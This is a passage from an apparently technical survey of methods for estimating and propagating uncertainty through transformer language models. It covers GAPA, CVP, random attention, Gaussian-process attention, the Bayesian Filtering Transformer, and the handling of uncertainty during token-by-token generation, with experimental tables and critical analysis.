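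The model normalises its vectors with RMSNorm, which divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries. GAPA uses this ordinary divisor to compute the means, but computes the variances with a divisor that includes the uncertainty. This preserves the original means, which CVP's rule would change.

The task was to tell whether a passage came from unused parts of WikiText-103 or from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. At each position in the passage, the program kept the 512 most likely tokens, drew 512 sets of logits and computed the mutual information, which it then averaged over the passage.

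For comparison, Bergna and colleagues used the entropy of the model's ordinary output, with the temperature that gave the best AUROC on the test passages themselves. Tuning on the test data would be cheating in a real application, but here it shows the most that changing a single temperature could achieve. GAPA did better than this with about 1,000 centres or more. A last-layer Laplace approximation did no better than chance, apparently because its curvature estimate was close to zero.

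Later layers generally gave better results, though performance dropped markedly in the middle of the network. The tests of cluster size placed GAPA in layer 27, which is the last of LLaMA-3.2-3B's 28 blocks if the count starts at zero. Uncertainty added there would then pass through one matrix, a residual addition, the final normalisation and the unembedding, but no attention layer. This is therefore weak evidence that propagation works through a whole transformer.

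In a small classifier of clothing images, adding GAPA to more layers also had little benefit. Using it in all four layers instead of only the last raised the AUROC for recognising an unfamiliar dataset from 0.973 to 0.974, but worsened the NLL from 0.353 to 0.384. Using it only in the third layer gave the lowest NLL, 0.309, but reduced the AUROC to 0.901.

The LLaMA experiment tested whether GAPA can separate passages from two sources, not whether it detects errors. Suppose the model makes a serious mistake in 20 of 100 passages from each source. A score that depended only on the source could have an AUROC of 1 for separating the sources, but it would have an AUROC of only 0.5 for finding the mistakes, because they are equally common in both.

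Bergna and colleagues acknowledge that OpenWebText is probably familiar to LLaMA, and call it unfamiliar only relative to their method. The variance depends on which text the researchers recorded in the cache. If they had filled it from OpenWebText instead, the Wikipedia passages would probably have received the higher variance, even though the model would be the same.

The temperature comparison is also narrow. It puts a limit on one kind of output score but provides little evidence about hidden-state classifiers or other methods that use activations. The language experiment did not test the obvious alternative, which is to measure the distance from a passage's activations to the nearest cached ones, with no Gaussian process and no propagation. The contribution of the propagation itself is therefore unknown.

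### The five conditions

None of the three methods meets all the conditions for an end-to-end treatment.

| Condition | Streamlining on GPT-2 | CVP | GAPA on LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain embeddings | No | Possible with IVON, but not tested separately | No |
| Uncertainty through every layer | Last four blocks only, fixed attention weights | All layers, but fixed attention weights | From the chosen layer onward, fixed attention weights |
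| Important correlations kept | No | No, though fitted factors offset some errors | No |
| Average taken after the softmax | Approximated by a formula | Yes | Yes, over the 512 likeliest tokens |
| Consistency across generated tokens | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

CVP comes closest to propagating uncertainty through a whole transformer in one pass, but Wieczorek and colleagues limit their claims to encoder-style models and convolutional networks, and leave text generation to future work. CVP also needs roughly twice the memory because it stores a variance as well as a mean for each weight and activation.

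CVP's per-layer factors might work poorly in a language model. As the previous section showed, treating attention weights as fixed and values as independent underestimates errors that tokens share, and the underestimate grows with the number of tokens. Every image of a given size has the same number of patches (196 in a typical ViT-Base), so one factor per layer can compensate. A language model may receive ten tokens or ten thousand, and a factor that suits one length would be wrong for the other. Developers could fit factors that vary with length, but nobody seems to have tried this.

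### Later work on models that generate text

Decoder models, which generate text one token at a time, have attracted other approaches since. In May 2026, *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* described a method from March of that year as the only computationally tractable variance-based approach its authors knew of at this scale. That method, from *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, applies the delta method once to the entire model instead of at each layer. If $g$ is the gradient of an output probability $p$ with respect to all the weights, then

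$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p] \approx g^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}[\theta]\,g$$

The method assumes that all weights have the same variance and are uncorrelated, so the result is proportional to the squared length of $g$. Computing it takes one backward pass.

This avoids several of the problems above. The gradient includes the effect of every query and key matrix on the attention weights and accounts for the dependence between the two terms of a residual addition. When the same matrix acts on many tokens, its effects add up or cancel as they should. However, the method does not use the posterior, so it treats a rare token's embedding as no more uncertain than that of a common word. The tangent also becomes inaccurate if the weights are very uncertain.

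*Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (November 2026) takes a different shortcut for models that generate text from images and other inputs. For each token, it saves the hidden states from the last five layers and mixes them in random proportions. It passes ten mixtures through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, which gives ten probability distributions without running the model again. The differences among these distributions show how much the prediction changes over the last layers. All ten come from the same weights, so they cannot show what another plausible set of weights would have predicted. The average mixture weights the five layers equally, so it differs from the state the model uses for its answer.

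*Flowing with Confidence* (2026) applies layer-by-layer propagation outside language, to flow models, which turn random noise into a sample by moving it in small steps at a learned velocity. At each step, the method computes the mean and variance of that velocity in a single pass through the network, moves the sample along the mean, and records how the variance changes. This would be harder to do with a language model, because each step has to choose one token from a fixed vocabulary, and two tokens have no useful average to continue from.

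## Can attention weights and activations be given distributions during training?

Streamlining, CVP and GAPA add variances to transformers whose layers normally compute with single numbers. Other researchers have made the transformer's attention weights or activations random and trained it to predict well despite the noise. Such models often predict slightly better than ordinary transformers, but it is much less clear whether their variances measure a lack of knowledge.

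### A Dirichlet distribution over attention weights

In *Pathologies in Priors and Inference for Bayesian Transformers*, Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021) tried giving attention weights distributions after posteriors over the learned weights had worked badly. They trained transformers to label words with their parts of speech, recognise handwritten digits and fit two synthetic datasets.

| Method | Parts of speech, accuracy | ECE | Digits, accuracy | ECE |
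|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1% | 3.0% | 97.9% | 2.2% |
| Ensemble of 30 | 97.1% | 2.6% | 98.3% | 3.3% |
| Variational posterior over weights | 87.1% | 5.2% | 10.1% | 9.7% |
| Laplace posterior over weights | 95.9% | 4.8% | 97.2% | 3.5% |
| Dropout with a learned rate | 96.4% | 3.1% | 98.1% | 2.0% |
| Gaussian noise on attention scores | 96.9% | 2.7% | 97.9% | 2.3% |
| Dirichlet attention weights | 96.8% | 2.9% | 97.4% | 3.1% |

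The variational posterior was no better than guessing on the digits, and changing its shape made little difference. The Laplace approximation did better, but was still less accurate and less well calibrated than ordinary training.

Cinquin and colleagues partly blamed the prior. When they drew weights from the usual Gaussian priors, many draws gave confident predictions for the digits, although a sensible prior would make all ten digits about equally likely. Priors based on the weights of trained transformers fixed this and improved the likelihood by up to 33% on the digits, but by only about 2% on parts of speech. The researchers suspect that the relation between a transformer's weights and its predictions is too complex for anyone to choose a good prior over the weights.

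These results don't rule out posteriors over weights. A classifier that does no better than chance suggests that training failed, and GPT-2 models trained with IVON have since predicted slightly better than those trained with AdamW.

The proposed alternative computes the ordinary attention weights $A_t$ for token $t$, then draws the weights it will use from a Dirichlet distribution, whose samples are positive shares that add up to one:

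$$\alpha_t \sim \mathrm{Dirichlet}(a A_t), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\alpha_{ts}) = \frac{A_{ts}(1-A_{ts})}{a+1}$$

Variational inference learns the sharpness $a$, which controls the spread. With $a = 9$, a weight that averages 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.16. Each run passes one draw to the next layer, so it takes several runs to see the uncertainty in the output.

Because every draw adds up to one, this design avoids an error of the score-variance rule in the two-token example. With known values $v_s$ and an average output of $\bar y_t$, the variance of the head's output is

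$$\mathrm{Var}(y_t) = \frac{1}{a+1}\sum_s A_{ts}(v_s - \bar y_t)^2$$

which is zero when all the values are equal, as it should be.

However, the variance of an attention weight depends only on its average and on $a$, so a rare token and a common one with the same average weight get the same variance. Cinquin and colleagues also let $a$ depend on the input, but this did not consistently help.

Their results for Dirichlet attention were mixed too. On one synthetic dataset it had a much better log-likelihood than ordinary training (−22.0 against −26.2), but the squared error of its predicted variance was about 30 times as large. It also had a higher ECE than simple Gaussian noise on both real tasks.

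### Random noise on attention scores

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Attention Modules*, had already made attention weights random in a way that works with pretrained models. Their method multiplies the exponential of each attention score $e_{ts}$ by a positive random number $\xi_{ts}$ with a mean of 1, then normalises:

$$\alpha_{ts} = \frac{\exp(e_{ts})\,\xi_{ts}}{\sum_u \exp(e_{tu})\,\xi_{tu}}$$

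The best version draws $\xi$ from a Weibull distribution. Training maximises the average log-likelihood minus a KL term, which keeps the distribution of $\xi$ close to a prior computed from the keys. This prior represents each token's importance before the query is taken into account.

A little algebra shows what the noise does. The logarithm of a Weibull variable is a constant minus $g/k$, where $k$ is the shape of the Weibull distribution and $g$ follows a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.28. The constant cancels in the normalisation, which leaves

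$$\alpha_t = \mathrm{softmax}(e_t - g_t/k)$$

The developer chooses one $k$ for the whole model. If $k$ is 10, every score gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.13, whether or not the model has learned the token well. Training can only change how much the noise matters, by moving the scores closer together or further apart.

Queries and keys in later layers depend on earlier draws, so repeated runs carry the uncertainty through the layers. But for a single prediction, Fan and colleagues replace the random numbers with their means, which restores ordinary attention and removes the variance.

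They fine-tuned ALBERT-base, a small relative of BERT with about 12 million parameters. The score rose from 86.5 to 88.5 on the sentence-pair task MRPC and from 85.1 to 85.6 on MNLI, and question-answering scores rose by about half a point or less. In a separate translation model, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 32.8 to 33.8. None of these text results measures the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

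Fan and colleagues did test it on questions about images, using a score that rewards a model for being uncertain about its mistakes and certain about its correct answers. The score rose from 70.0 with dropout alone to 71.2 with dropout and random attention.

At least some of the accuracy gain seems to come from the noise itself, which can prevent overfitting as dropout does. On three graph datasets, a version without the KL term kept 40% to 79% of the gain.

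A follow-up, *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks* (2021), adds small layers that compute the distributions and connects the random attention weights in a hierarchy.

### Sampling over learned centroids

Pei, Wang and Szarvas (2021), in *Transformer Uncertainty Estimation with Hierarchical Stochastic Attention*, also used Gumbel noise. Their Gumbel-softmax adds the noise to a set of scores and divides by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax. Applying it to attention alone gave either good accuracy on familiar data or good results on unfamiliar data, depending on the temperature, so they added a second source of randomness:

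1. Compare each key with a set of learned vectors, called centroids, and use Gumbel-softmax to turn the similarities into random shares.
2. Mix the centroids in these shares to make a new key.
3. Compare the query with the new keys and apply Gumbel-softmax again to get the attention weights.
4. Average the values using these weights.

Training minimises the usual classification loss and draws fresh noise on every pass. At test time, ten runs give ten predictions. The next layer again receives a single draw in each run.

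In the main experiment, the researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 128-dimensional embeddings to judge IMDB film reviews, then tested it on product reviews. The table shows the mean accuracy and its standard deviation over ten runs, or over ten networks for the ensemble. The last column gives the second standard deviation divided by the first.

| Method | Film reviews | Customer reviews | Ratio |
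|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 87.0% | 65.0% | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout, rate 0.1 | 87.0 ± 0.08% | 63.4 ± 0.76% | 10 |
| Ensemble | 86.9 ± 0.23% | 64.2 ± 1.59% | 7 |
| Random attention only, $\tau = 1$ | 82.6 ± 0.09% | 67.9 ± 0.63% | 7 |
| Random centroids and attention | 87.6 ± 0.02% | 67.1 ± 0.40% | 24 |

Much of the larger spread on unfamiliar data, which Pei and colleagues treat as a good sign, comes from the size of the test sets. They used 25,000 film reviews but only 500 customer reviews. If random noise flips individual answers independently, the standard deviation of the accuracy shrinks with the square root of the number of reviews. It would then be about 7 times as large for the customer reviews, even if the model were equally uncertain about both kinds.

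By this rough calculation, the ensemble and the simpler random attention were no more uncertain about customer reviews. The full method was more uncertain, with a ratio about three times the expected one, but its ratio fell to 12 when the second temperature was slightly higher (30 instead of 20).

The second task, judging whether sentences are acceptable English, used an eight-layer model. The spread in test-set accuracy was 5.4 times as large on unfamiliar sentences as on familiar ones with the new method, and 5.5 times as large with Monte Carlo dropout. That spread doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong, so these results provide little evidence about selective prediction.

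### Attention as a Gaussian process

GAPA gets its variances from a Gaussian process, which predicts a new value by weighting known ones according to similarity, much as attention does. *Calibrating Transformers via Sparse Gaussian Processes* (Chen and Li, 2023) used this resemblance to give attention a variance.

They replace softmax with a kernel, a symmetric measure of similarity. If $K_{qk}$ contains the similarities between queries and keys, the mean and covariance of one dimension of the output are

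$$m = K_{qk}v, \qquad \Sigma = K_{qq} + K_{qk}\big(K_{kk}^{-1} S K_{kk}^{-1} - K_{kk}^{-1}\big)K_{kq}$$

Here $S$ is a learned covariance. If $S = K_{kk}$, the bracket is zero and the output keeps its prior variance, $K_{qq}$. A smaller $S$ lowers the variance for queries that resemble the keys.

The time this takes grows with the cube of the text's length, and $S$ would have to change with each text. Chen and Li therefore compute the variance from a small set of global keys that all texts share. A query far from these keys tends to get a higher variance, much as in GAPA, but here training fits the reference points and their covariance along with the rest of the network.

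Training maximises the average log-likelihood minus a KL term. Every head passes on a sample from its output distribution, so uncertainty is carried through all the attention layers.

Chen and Li trained transformers from scratch on IMDB and on CoLA, the collection of acceptable and unacceptable sentences that Pei and colleagues also used. The method was better calibrated than ordinary training, Monte Carlo dropout and SNGP on both datasets and on unfamiliar CoLA sentences, with similar or better accuracy. A last-layer Laplace approximation had a lower calibration error on the unfamiliar sentences but was less accurate. The tests on unfamiliar data did not include temperature scaling.

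They used only images to test whether the model could recognise unfamiliar inputs. They ranked eight methods by AUROC in each of six tests, with 1 as the best rank. The model's average rank was 4.5, compared with 6.2 for ordinary training, 5.7 for Monte Carlo dropout, 4.3 for the last-layer Laplace approximation and 1.7 for an ensemble of ordinary networks. An ensemble of the new models did best, at 1.3. Giving every attention layer a distribution therefore did better than ordinary training, but no better than giving one to only the last layer.

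The symmetric kernel requires the same matrix for queries and keys, so "it" has to be as relevant to "dog" as "dog" is to "it". Bui, Tran Huu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Kernel Attention with Correlated Gaussian Process Representation* that this limits what a transformer can represent, and they remove the restriction by using two correlated Gaussian processes. *Diffusion-Inspired Reconfiguration of Transformers for Uncertainty Calibration* (2026) describes another version with two processes, called KEP-SVGP. Chen and Li note that no existing pretrained model uses their form of attention, so they had no model to fine-tune. They left pretraining and text generation to future work.

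*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the computation much faster by approximating the kernel with random features, so the time grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The paper reports better calibration and similar accuracy on image and text classification.

In their version, the keys and values of the current text act as the process's data, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$:

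$$\Sigma = K_{qq} - K_{qk}(K_{kk} + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}K_{kq}$$

Suppose a token has a prior variance of 1, $\sigma^2 = 1$, and all other tokens are ignored. If queries and keys share a matrix, the token's variance is $1/(1+1) = 0.5$. If the text contains ten identical copies of the token, the variance is $1/(1+10)$, or about 0.09. Repeating a word makes the model look more certain, although its training data haven't changed.

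### Random neurons in a language model

In *Variational Neurons in Transformers for Language Modeling*, each feed-forward unit computes a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ from its input $x$ and a short memory $h$ of its own recent states. It then draws a hidden value $z$ and converts it into an activation $y$:

$$z = \mu(x,h) + \sigma(x,h)\,\epsilon, \qquad y = g(z)$$

Training adds two terms to the next-token loss. One is a KL term that keeps $z$ close to what the unit's memory predicts. The other controls the average size of $\mu$, because the random part of the network stops contributing when that average is too small and becomes unstable when it is too large. Each run passes on one sample, and the final prediction averages the probabilities from several runs.

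The main experiment used about 20,000 examples of prompts and stories, with a fifth held out. The model had frozen GPT-style embeddings and three layers of random units, and the paper gives no parameter count. Its perplexity was 105.3, compared with 119.0 for an ordinary model of the same overall design, and its next-token accuracy was 24.0% versus 22.6%. Its calibration was worse, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.1% versus 3.5%. In a smaller comparison with 2,000 examples, ECE was better, at 4.4% versus 6.0%.

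The ordinary model began to overfit after the third of five passes through the data, while the random one kept improving. As with Fan and colleagues' method, the noise may have helped mainly by preventing overfitting.

The random model's most likely next token changed in about 25% of repeated runs, and its mutual information was 0.136. Both measures were about zero for the ordinary model. Any model with random units will vary between runs, however, and the experiments did not test whether this one varied more when it was wrong or when the text was unfamiliar. Nearly all of the randomness was in the first layer, because the KL terms of the second and third layers had fallen to about 0.00001.

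### A precision for every token

The Bayesian Filtering Transformer (BFT), from a team at LinkedIn, draws no random numbers. Long, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Tracked Transformer via Kalman Filtering, Kriging and Process Noise*, give every entry of a token's vector $h$ a precision $\lambda$, the inverse of its variance, and update both in each layer:

1. Multiply each attention weight by the average precision of the token it refers to, and renormalise. Call the new weights $\tilde\alpha_{ts}$ and the resulting average of the values $e_t$.
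2. Estimate the variance of $e_t$ from how much the values differ, where $d$ is the size of a key:

$$\mathrm{Var}(e_t) = \frac{\sum_s \tilde\alpha_{ts}(v_s - e_t)^2 + 1/d}{n_{\text{eff}} + 1}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_s \tilde\alpha_{ts}^2}$$

3. Replace the residual addition with a weighted one. With $\lambda_{\text{obs}} = 1/\mathrm{Var}(e_t)$,

$$K = \frac{\lambda_{\text{obs}}}{\lambda + \lambda_{\text{obs}}}, \qquad h' = h + K e_t, \qquad \lambda' = \lambda + \lambda_{\text{obs}}$$

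4. Pass the precision through the feed-forward part with the delta method and add some learned noise $Q$:

$$\lambda'' = \Big(\frac{(1+J)^2}{\lambda'} + Q\Big)^{-1}$$

$J$ is the slope of each output entry with respect to the same entry of the input. Unlike the residual rules of Streamlining and CVP, step 4 therefore partly accounts for the dependence between $x$ and $h(x)$.

The variance reaches the next layer in a single pass, but the model still outputs one set of probabilities. Long and colleagues did not test the model's calibration.

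The BFT paper presents step 3 as a Kalman update, but the standard update is $h' = h + K(e_t - h)$. If the estimate and the measurement are both 2 and $K$ is 0.5, a Kalman filter keeps the estimate at 2, while BFT moves it to 3. In BFT, $K$ works more like a gate that limits how much attention can add to the vector.

The variance in step 2 is also hard to interpret as an error. Suppose a head with $d = 64$ attends equally to two tokens. If their values are +1 and −1, the estimated variance is 0.34, and if both are +1, it is 0.005. Yet the values could be known exactly in both cases. As with UAT-LITE, the difficulty is that words carry different information, so a varied context is not necessarily unreliable.

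Long and colleagues mostly tested BFT on two-layer models that recommend products or films. The share of cases with the right item among the top ten suggestions rose in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 15%. On sports products, this share rose by 14.5% for the rarest fifth of items and by 0.4% for the most popular fifth.

They also fine-tuned TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions from SQuAD after replacing some words in the answers with wrong ones. The table shows F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, averaged over 20 runs.

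| Share of answer words replaced | Ordinary fine-tuning | BFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.331 | 0.359 |
| 10% | 0.290 | 0.288 |
| 20% | 0.293 | 0.300 |
| 30% | 0.280 | 0.291 |
| 40% | 0.284 | 0.299 |

Over all five settings, BFT raised F1 by 3.9%. Its largest gain was on clean data, although Long and colleagues expected precision to help most when data are noisy. In a second test, which mixed one useful passage with irrelevant ones, F1 rose from 0.137 to 0.148 overall. The gain was again largest with the fewest irrelevant passages.

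TinyLlama appears to be the largest language model trained with any of the methods in this section, and it had already gone through ordinary pretraining. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026), a related design, also applies Bayesian filtering to language modelling, giving more precise observations more influence.

### Does the noise represent ignorance?

A common objection to all these methods is that a model may learn whatever variance helps its training, regardless of what it knows. The training objectives show why this is a serious concern. With a distribution over the learned weights, the variational objective has one KL term for the whole dataset. With separate random attention weights or activations $z_i$ for each of the $N$ examples, it has a KL term for every example:

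$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q(z_i)}\big[\ell_i(z_i)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_i)\,\|\,p(z_i)\big)\Big)$$

Doubling the data doubles the total loss in both cases. The single KL term for the learned weights stays the same, so their distribution gets narrower. The separate KL terms double along with the loss, so the best amount of noise stays roughly the same.

The loss term alone would remove any noise that changes the predictions without improving their average. Suppose two next words are equally likely. Always giving each word a probability of 0.5 results in an average loss of 1 bit. Randomly giving one word 0.99 and the other 0.01 results in an average loss of 3.3 bits, although each word's average probability is still 0.5. The KL term or a fixed noise level preserves the noise, and neither depends on how much the model has learned about a particular subject.

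The objection applies most directly to Fan and colleagues' method and to the variational neurons. It is weaker for Chen and Li's method because all texts share the global keys and their covariance, so more data could in principle narrow the distribution.

BFT is a clear example of the problem. In the model for sports products, Long and colleagues set each item's initial precision from its frequency, so rare items started with a lower precision than popular ones. By the second layer the order had reversed, with a precision of about 16 for rare items and 10 for popular ones. The model assigned higher reliability to its representations of rare items, even though it had less data about them. Long and colleagues conclude that precision tracking acts as a regulariser, which helps the feed-forward part learn to handle rare items during training.

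For the variational neurons, mutual information fell as the number of examples grew, from 0.183 with 2,000 to 0.169 with 10,000 and between 0.117 and 0.136 with about 20,000. The extra data may not be the cause, because the training settings also differed. The second and third layers were active with 2,000 examples but often nearly inactive with 20,000, and losing those sources of noise could explain the fall.

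Defenders can reply that the origin of the variance matters less than whether it rises on unfamiliar data. Even fixed noise could have this effect, because if unfamiliar text leads to attention scores that are close together, a small amount of noise will change the attention weights more and the predictions may vary more. Chen and Li's results on unfamiliar sentences and images support this reply. Pei and colleagues' results also support it, though less strongly after allowing for the size of the test sets. But last-layer Laplace recognised unfamiliar images about as well as Chen and Li's method, and ordinary ensembles did much better. Dropout matched Pei and colleagues' method on unfamiliar sentences.

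A more direct test would be to train the same model several times, each time with more text about the same subject and everything else unchanged. If the variance represents ignorance, it should decrease for questions about that subject and stay about the same for others.

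## What happens to the uncertainty when text is generated one token at a time?

Nearly all the experiments so far ended with a single prediction, such as a label for a sentence. A model that writes text makes hundreds of predictions in a row, and each depends on what it has already written. After every prediction, the program picks one token and feeds its embedding back into the model. That embedding is the same whether the token had a probability of 0.99 or 0.3, so it carries no information about how uncertain the choice was. Traces of the rejected alternatives may still survive in the model's activations at earlier positions.

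Programs also store, or cache, the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In a one-pass method such as CVP, every cached number would need a variance as well as a mean, which takes more memory. With Monte Carlo sampling, each set of weights needs its own cache. If a program drew new weights at every token but kept the old cache, it would compare the new queries with keys computed from different weights.

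### One set of weights for the whole text

The posterior predictive for a whole text averages the product of its token probabilities over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int \Big[\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, \theta)\Big]\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

The integral is outside the product because the same unknown weights produce every token. Averaging at every token puts it inside.

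The difference shown in the first section for a two-token town name grows quickly with length. Suppose a model writes ten tokens, each either A or B, and two hypotheses about its weights are equally likely. One gives A a probability of 0.9 at every step, and the other gives it 0.1. If the same hypothesis holds throughout, the chance that all ten tokens agree is $0.9^{10} + 0.1^{10}$, or about 0.35. If the hypothesis is redrawn at each step, the tokens are independent, with A and B equally likely, and the chance is $2 \times 0.5^{10}$, or about 0.002. In both cases, each token on its own has a 0.5 probability of being A.

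The gap is usually smaller in a real language model, because it conditions on its earlier tokens and tends to stay consistent with them. A model that has written "she" about someone will probably use "she" again under any plausible weights.

### The same average, step by step

The average over whole texts also has a form that works one token at a time. By the product rule, the probability of the next token is the probability of the text including that token, divided by the probability of the text before it. With $M$ samples from the posterior, this gives

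$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, \mathcal{D}) \approx \sum_{m=1}^{M} r_m\, p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, \theta_m), \qquad r_m = \frac{\prod_{s<t} p(y_s \mid x, y_{<s}, \theta_m)}{\sum_j \prod_{s<t} p(y_s \mid x, y_{<s}, \theta_j)}$$

Malinin and Gales give the same result as a ratio of two expectations. Each sample starts with a share $r_m$ of $1/M$, and its share grows when it predicts the chosen tokens well. In the example, a first A raises the share of the hypothesis that favours A from 0.5 to 0.9, so the next token is A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After a second A, the probability rises to 0.89. If the hypotheses are instead averaged with equal shares at every token, the probability of A stays at 0.5.

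The model generated these tokens itself, so reweighting the hypotheses to fit them adds no evidence about the world. It only keeps the text consistent with one hypothesis at a time. Each hypothesis keeps its original weight on average over all the texts the model could generate.

This is a problem for methods that give only a mean and a variance for each token. In the example, the probability of A has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.16 at every step, whether the hypothesis stays the same or not. The chance of two A's in a row depends on something else:

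$$\mathbb{E}[p_1 p_2] = \mathbb{E}[p_1]\,\mathbb{E}[p_2] + \mathrm{Cov}(p_1, p_2)$$

The covariance is 0.16 if the hypothesis stays the same and 0 if it changes, so the average product of the two probabilities is 0.41 or 0.25, respectively. Streamlining, CVP and GAPA do not record covariances between generated tokens. Even these covariances would not be enough for longer texts, where the average product also depends on how three or more probabilities vary together.

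*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* recovers part of the missing information. If $g_t$ is the gradient of token $t$'s probability with respect to the weights, the method's score for a text is

$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{T}\sum_t g_t \Big\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{T^2}\Big(\sum_t \lVert g_t\rVert^2 + \sum_{t \ne s} g_t^\top g_s\Big)$$

The cross-terms $g_t^\top g_s$ show whether the same change in the weights would move both probabilities. If the gradients have equal length, the score shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ when they are unrelated and doesn't shrink when they are identical. Averaging separate scores for each token would lose this distinction. However, the score is a single number for a finished text and doesn't provide the reweighted probabilities needed to choose the next token.

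### Joint predictions

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that the way to test whether a network distinguishes ambiguity from a lack of data is to have it predict several outcomes together. A single 50–50 prediction can look the same in both cases, as it did for models A and B earlier, but a joint prediction of two outcomes for the same input can show the difference.

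An epistemic neural network makes such joint predictions with an extra random input $z$, which it keeps the same for all the outcomes:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_\tau) = \int P(dz)\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x_t, z)\big)_{y_t}$$

This is the average over whole texts with $z$ in place of the weights. For text, each input $x_t$ would include the earlier tokens. Osband and colleagues prove that a network can do well on single predictions and still lead to decisions no better than random guessing. If a network's joint predictions have a low enough loss, the decisions based on them must be close to optimal.

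Their own design, the epinet, is a small network that takes $z$ and some of a larger network's activations as input, and adds its output to the larger network's logits. On ImageNet, a ResNet with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. The ResNet's predictions for individual images hardly changed, so the usual tests of accuracy would not have shown the improvement.

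One could draw a single $z$ for each generated text. The large network would need to run only once to score a finished text under many values of $z$. But its embeddings, attention weights and other activations would still have single values, so an epinet represents uncertainty about the output without carrying it through the layers.

### Averaging several models in practice

In theory, the weights should stay the same for a whole text, but Malinin and Gales got slightly better results by averaging at every token. They trained ten transformers for each of two translation tasks and six for speech recognition, each from a different random starting point. In the table, higher BLEU scores and lower word error rates are better.

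| Method | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Clear speech, word errors | Difficult speech, word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 28.8 | 45.4 | 5.6% | 14.7% |
| Average over whole texts | 29.9 | 46.3 | 4.5% | 12.6% |
| Average at every token | 30.1 | 46.5 | 4.2% | 11.3% |

Malinin and Gales suspect this is because their search procedure builds a text by choosing one token at a time. That can't be the full explanation, because averaging at every token also gave a lower NLL on the reference texts, where there was no search. On difficult speech, the NLL was 0.48 compared with 0.58.

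The small number of networks may be another reason. Averaging the networks' probabilities for a whole text can never give that text a higher probability than the best single network does. Suppose one network gives the two correct tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Both give the text a probability of 0.09, and so does their average. Averaging at every token gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, because each network's high probability offsets the other's low one. The reweighting also soon concentrates on one network. If one network gives every token a 10% higher probability than another, its share of the average is 117 times as large after 50 tokens. Six or ten networks are a crude approximation to a posterior, so these results don't show that holding the weights fixed is wrong in principle.

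The same experiments contain some of the best evidence that disagreement between models carries information that output probabilities lack. When the English–German networks received French sentences, they tended to copy them to the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was much worse than guessing at detecting this unfamiliar input, with an AUROC of at most 0.27. A measure of how far each network's predictions were from the ensemble's average reached about 0.80. Total uncertainty was better at finding poor translations of ordinary sentences, though, with a prediction-rejection ratio for English–German of 0.46, compared with 0.29 for the disagreement measure.

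*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* (Daheim, Meister and colleagues, 2025) uses sampled weights to choose the output text. Ordinary minimum Bayes risk decoding generates several candidate texts and picks the one most similar to the others on average. The paper's version generates candidates with several sets of weights, keeping the same set throughout each text. Comparing texts by similarity helps because two models will rarely generate identical long texts, even when the content is the same.

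With four sets of weights and ten texts from each, comparing every text with every other takes 1,600 comparisons. Comparing only texts generated with the same weights takes 400. Averaging the four models' probabilities at every token and generating just ten texts takes 100, but requires running all four models together for each token.

Daheim and colleagues report better output and fewer hallucinations in both fine-tuned models and models trained from scratch, sometimes with no extra computation. The gains were larger when the sampled models' predictions were more diverse. The average similarity also helped decide when the system should decline to answer.

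### Scoring chains of reasoning

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, estimate uncertainty for every token in a long written solution. Their method needs no training:

1. Generate a solution with the ordinary weights.
2. Add small random changes to the query and key matrices in every attention layer, using a low-rank form that requires few random numbers.
3. Compute the next-token probabilities with several such changes, and split the entropy at each token into expected entropy and mutual information.
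4. Add up the values over all the tokens.

The noise has the same standard deviation, 0.1, in every layer. Zhang, Shi and colleagues chose this value because it worked well in their tests, so the noise does not reflect how well training determined each weight. The embeddings, value matrices and feed-forward parts have no uncertainty.

TokUR averages at every token. Its paper describes holding the weights fixed as incompatible with generating text token by token, but the reweighted formula above makes it possible to do both. Averaging at every token worked better in an experiment on choosing among sampled solutions with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. That is a practical reason to prefer it, but it doesn't show that the resulting probabilities are more accurate.

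The next table shows how well different scores separated the same model's right and wrong solutions to three sets of maths problems, as measured by AUROC.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Average mutual information (TokUR) | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Length alone | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Summed log-likelihood | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
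| Summed mutual information (TokUR) | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Summed total entropy (TokUR) | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

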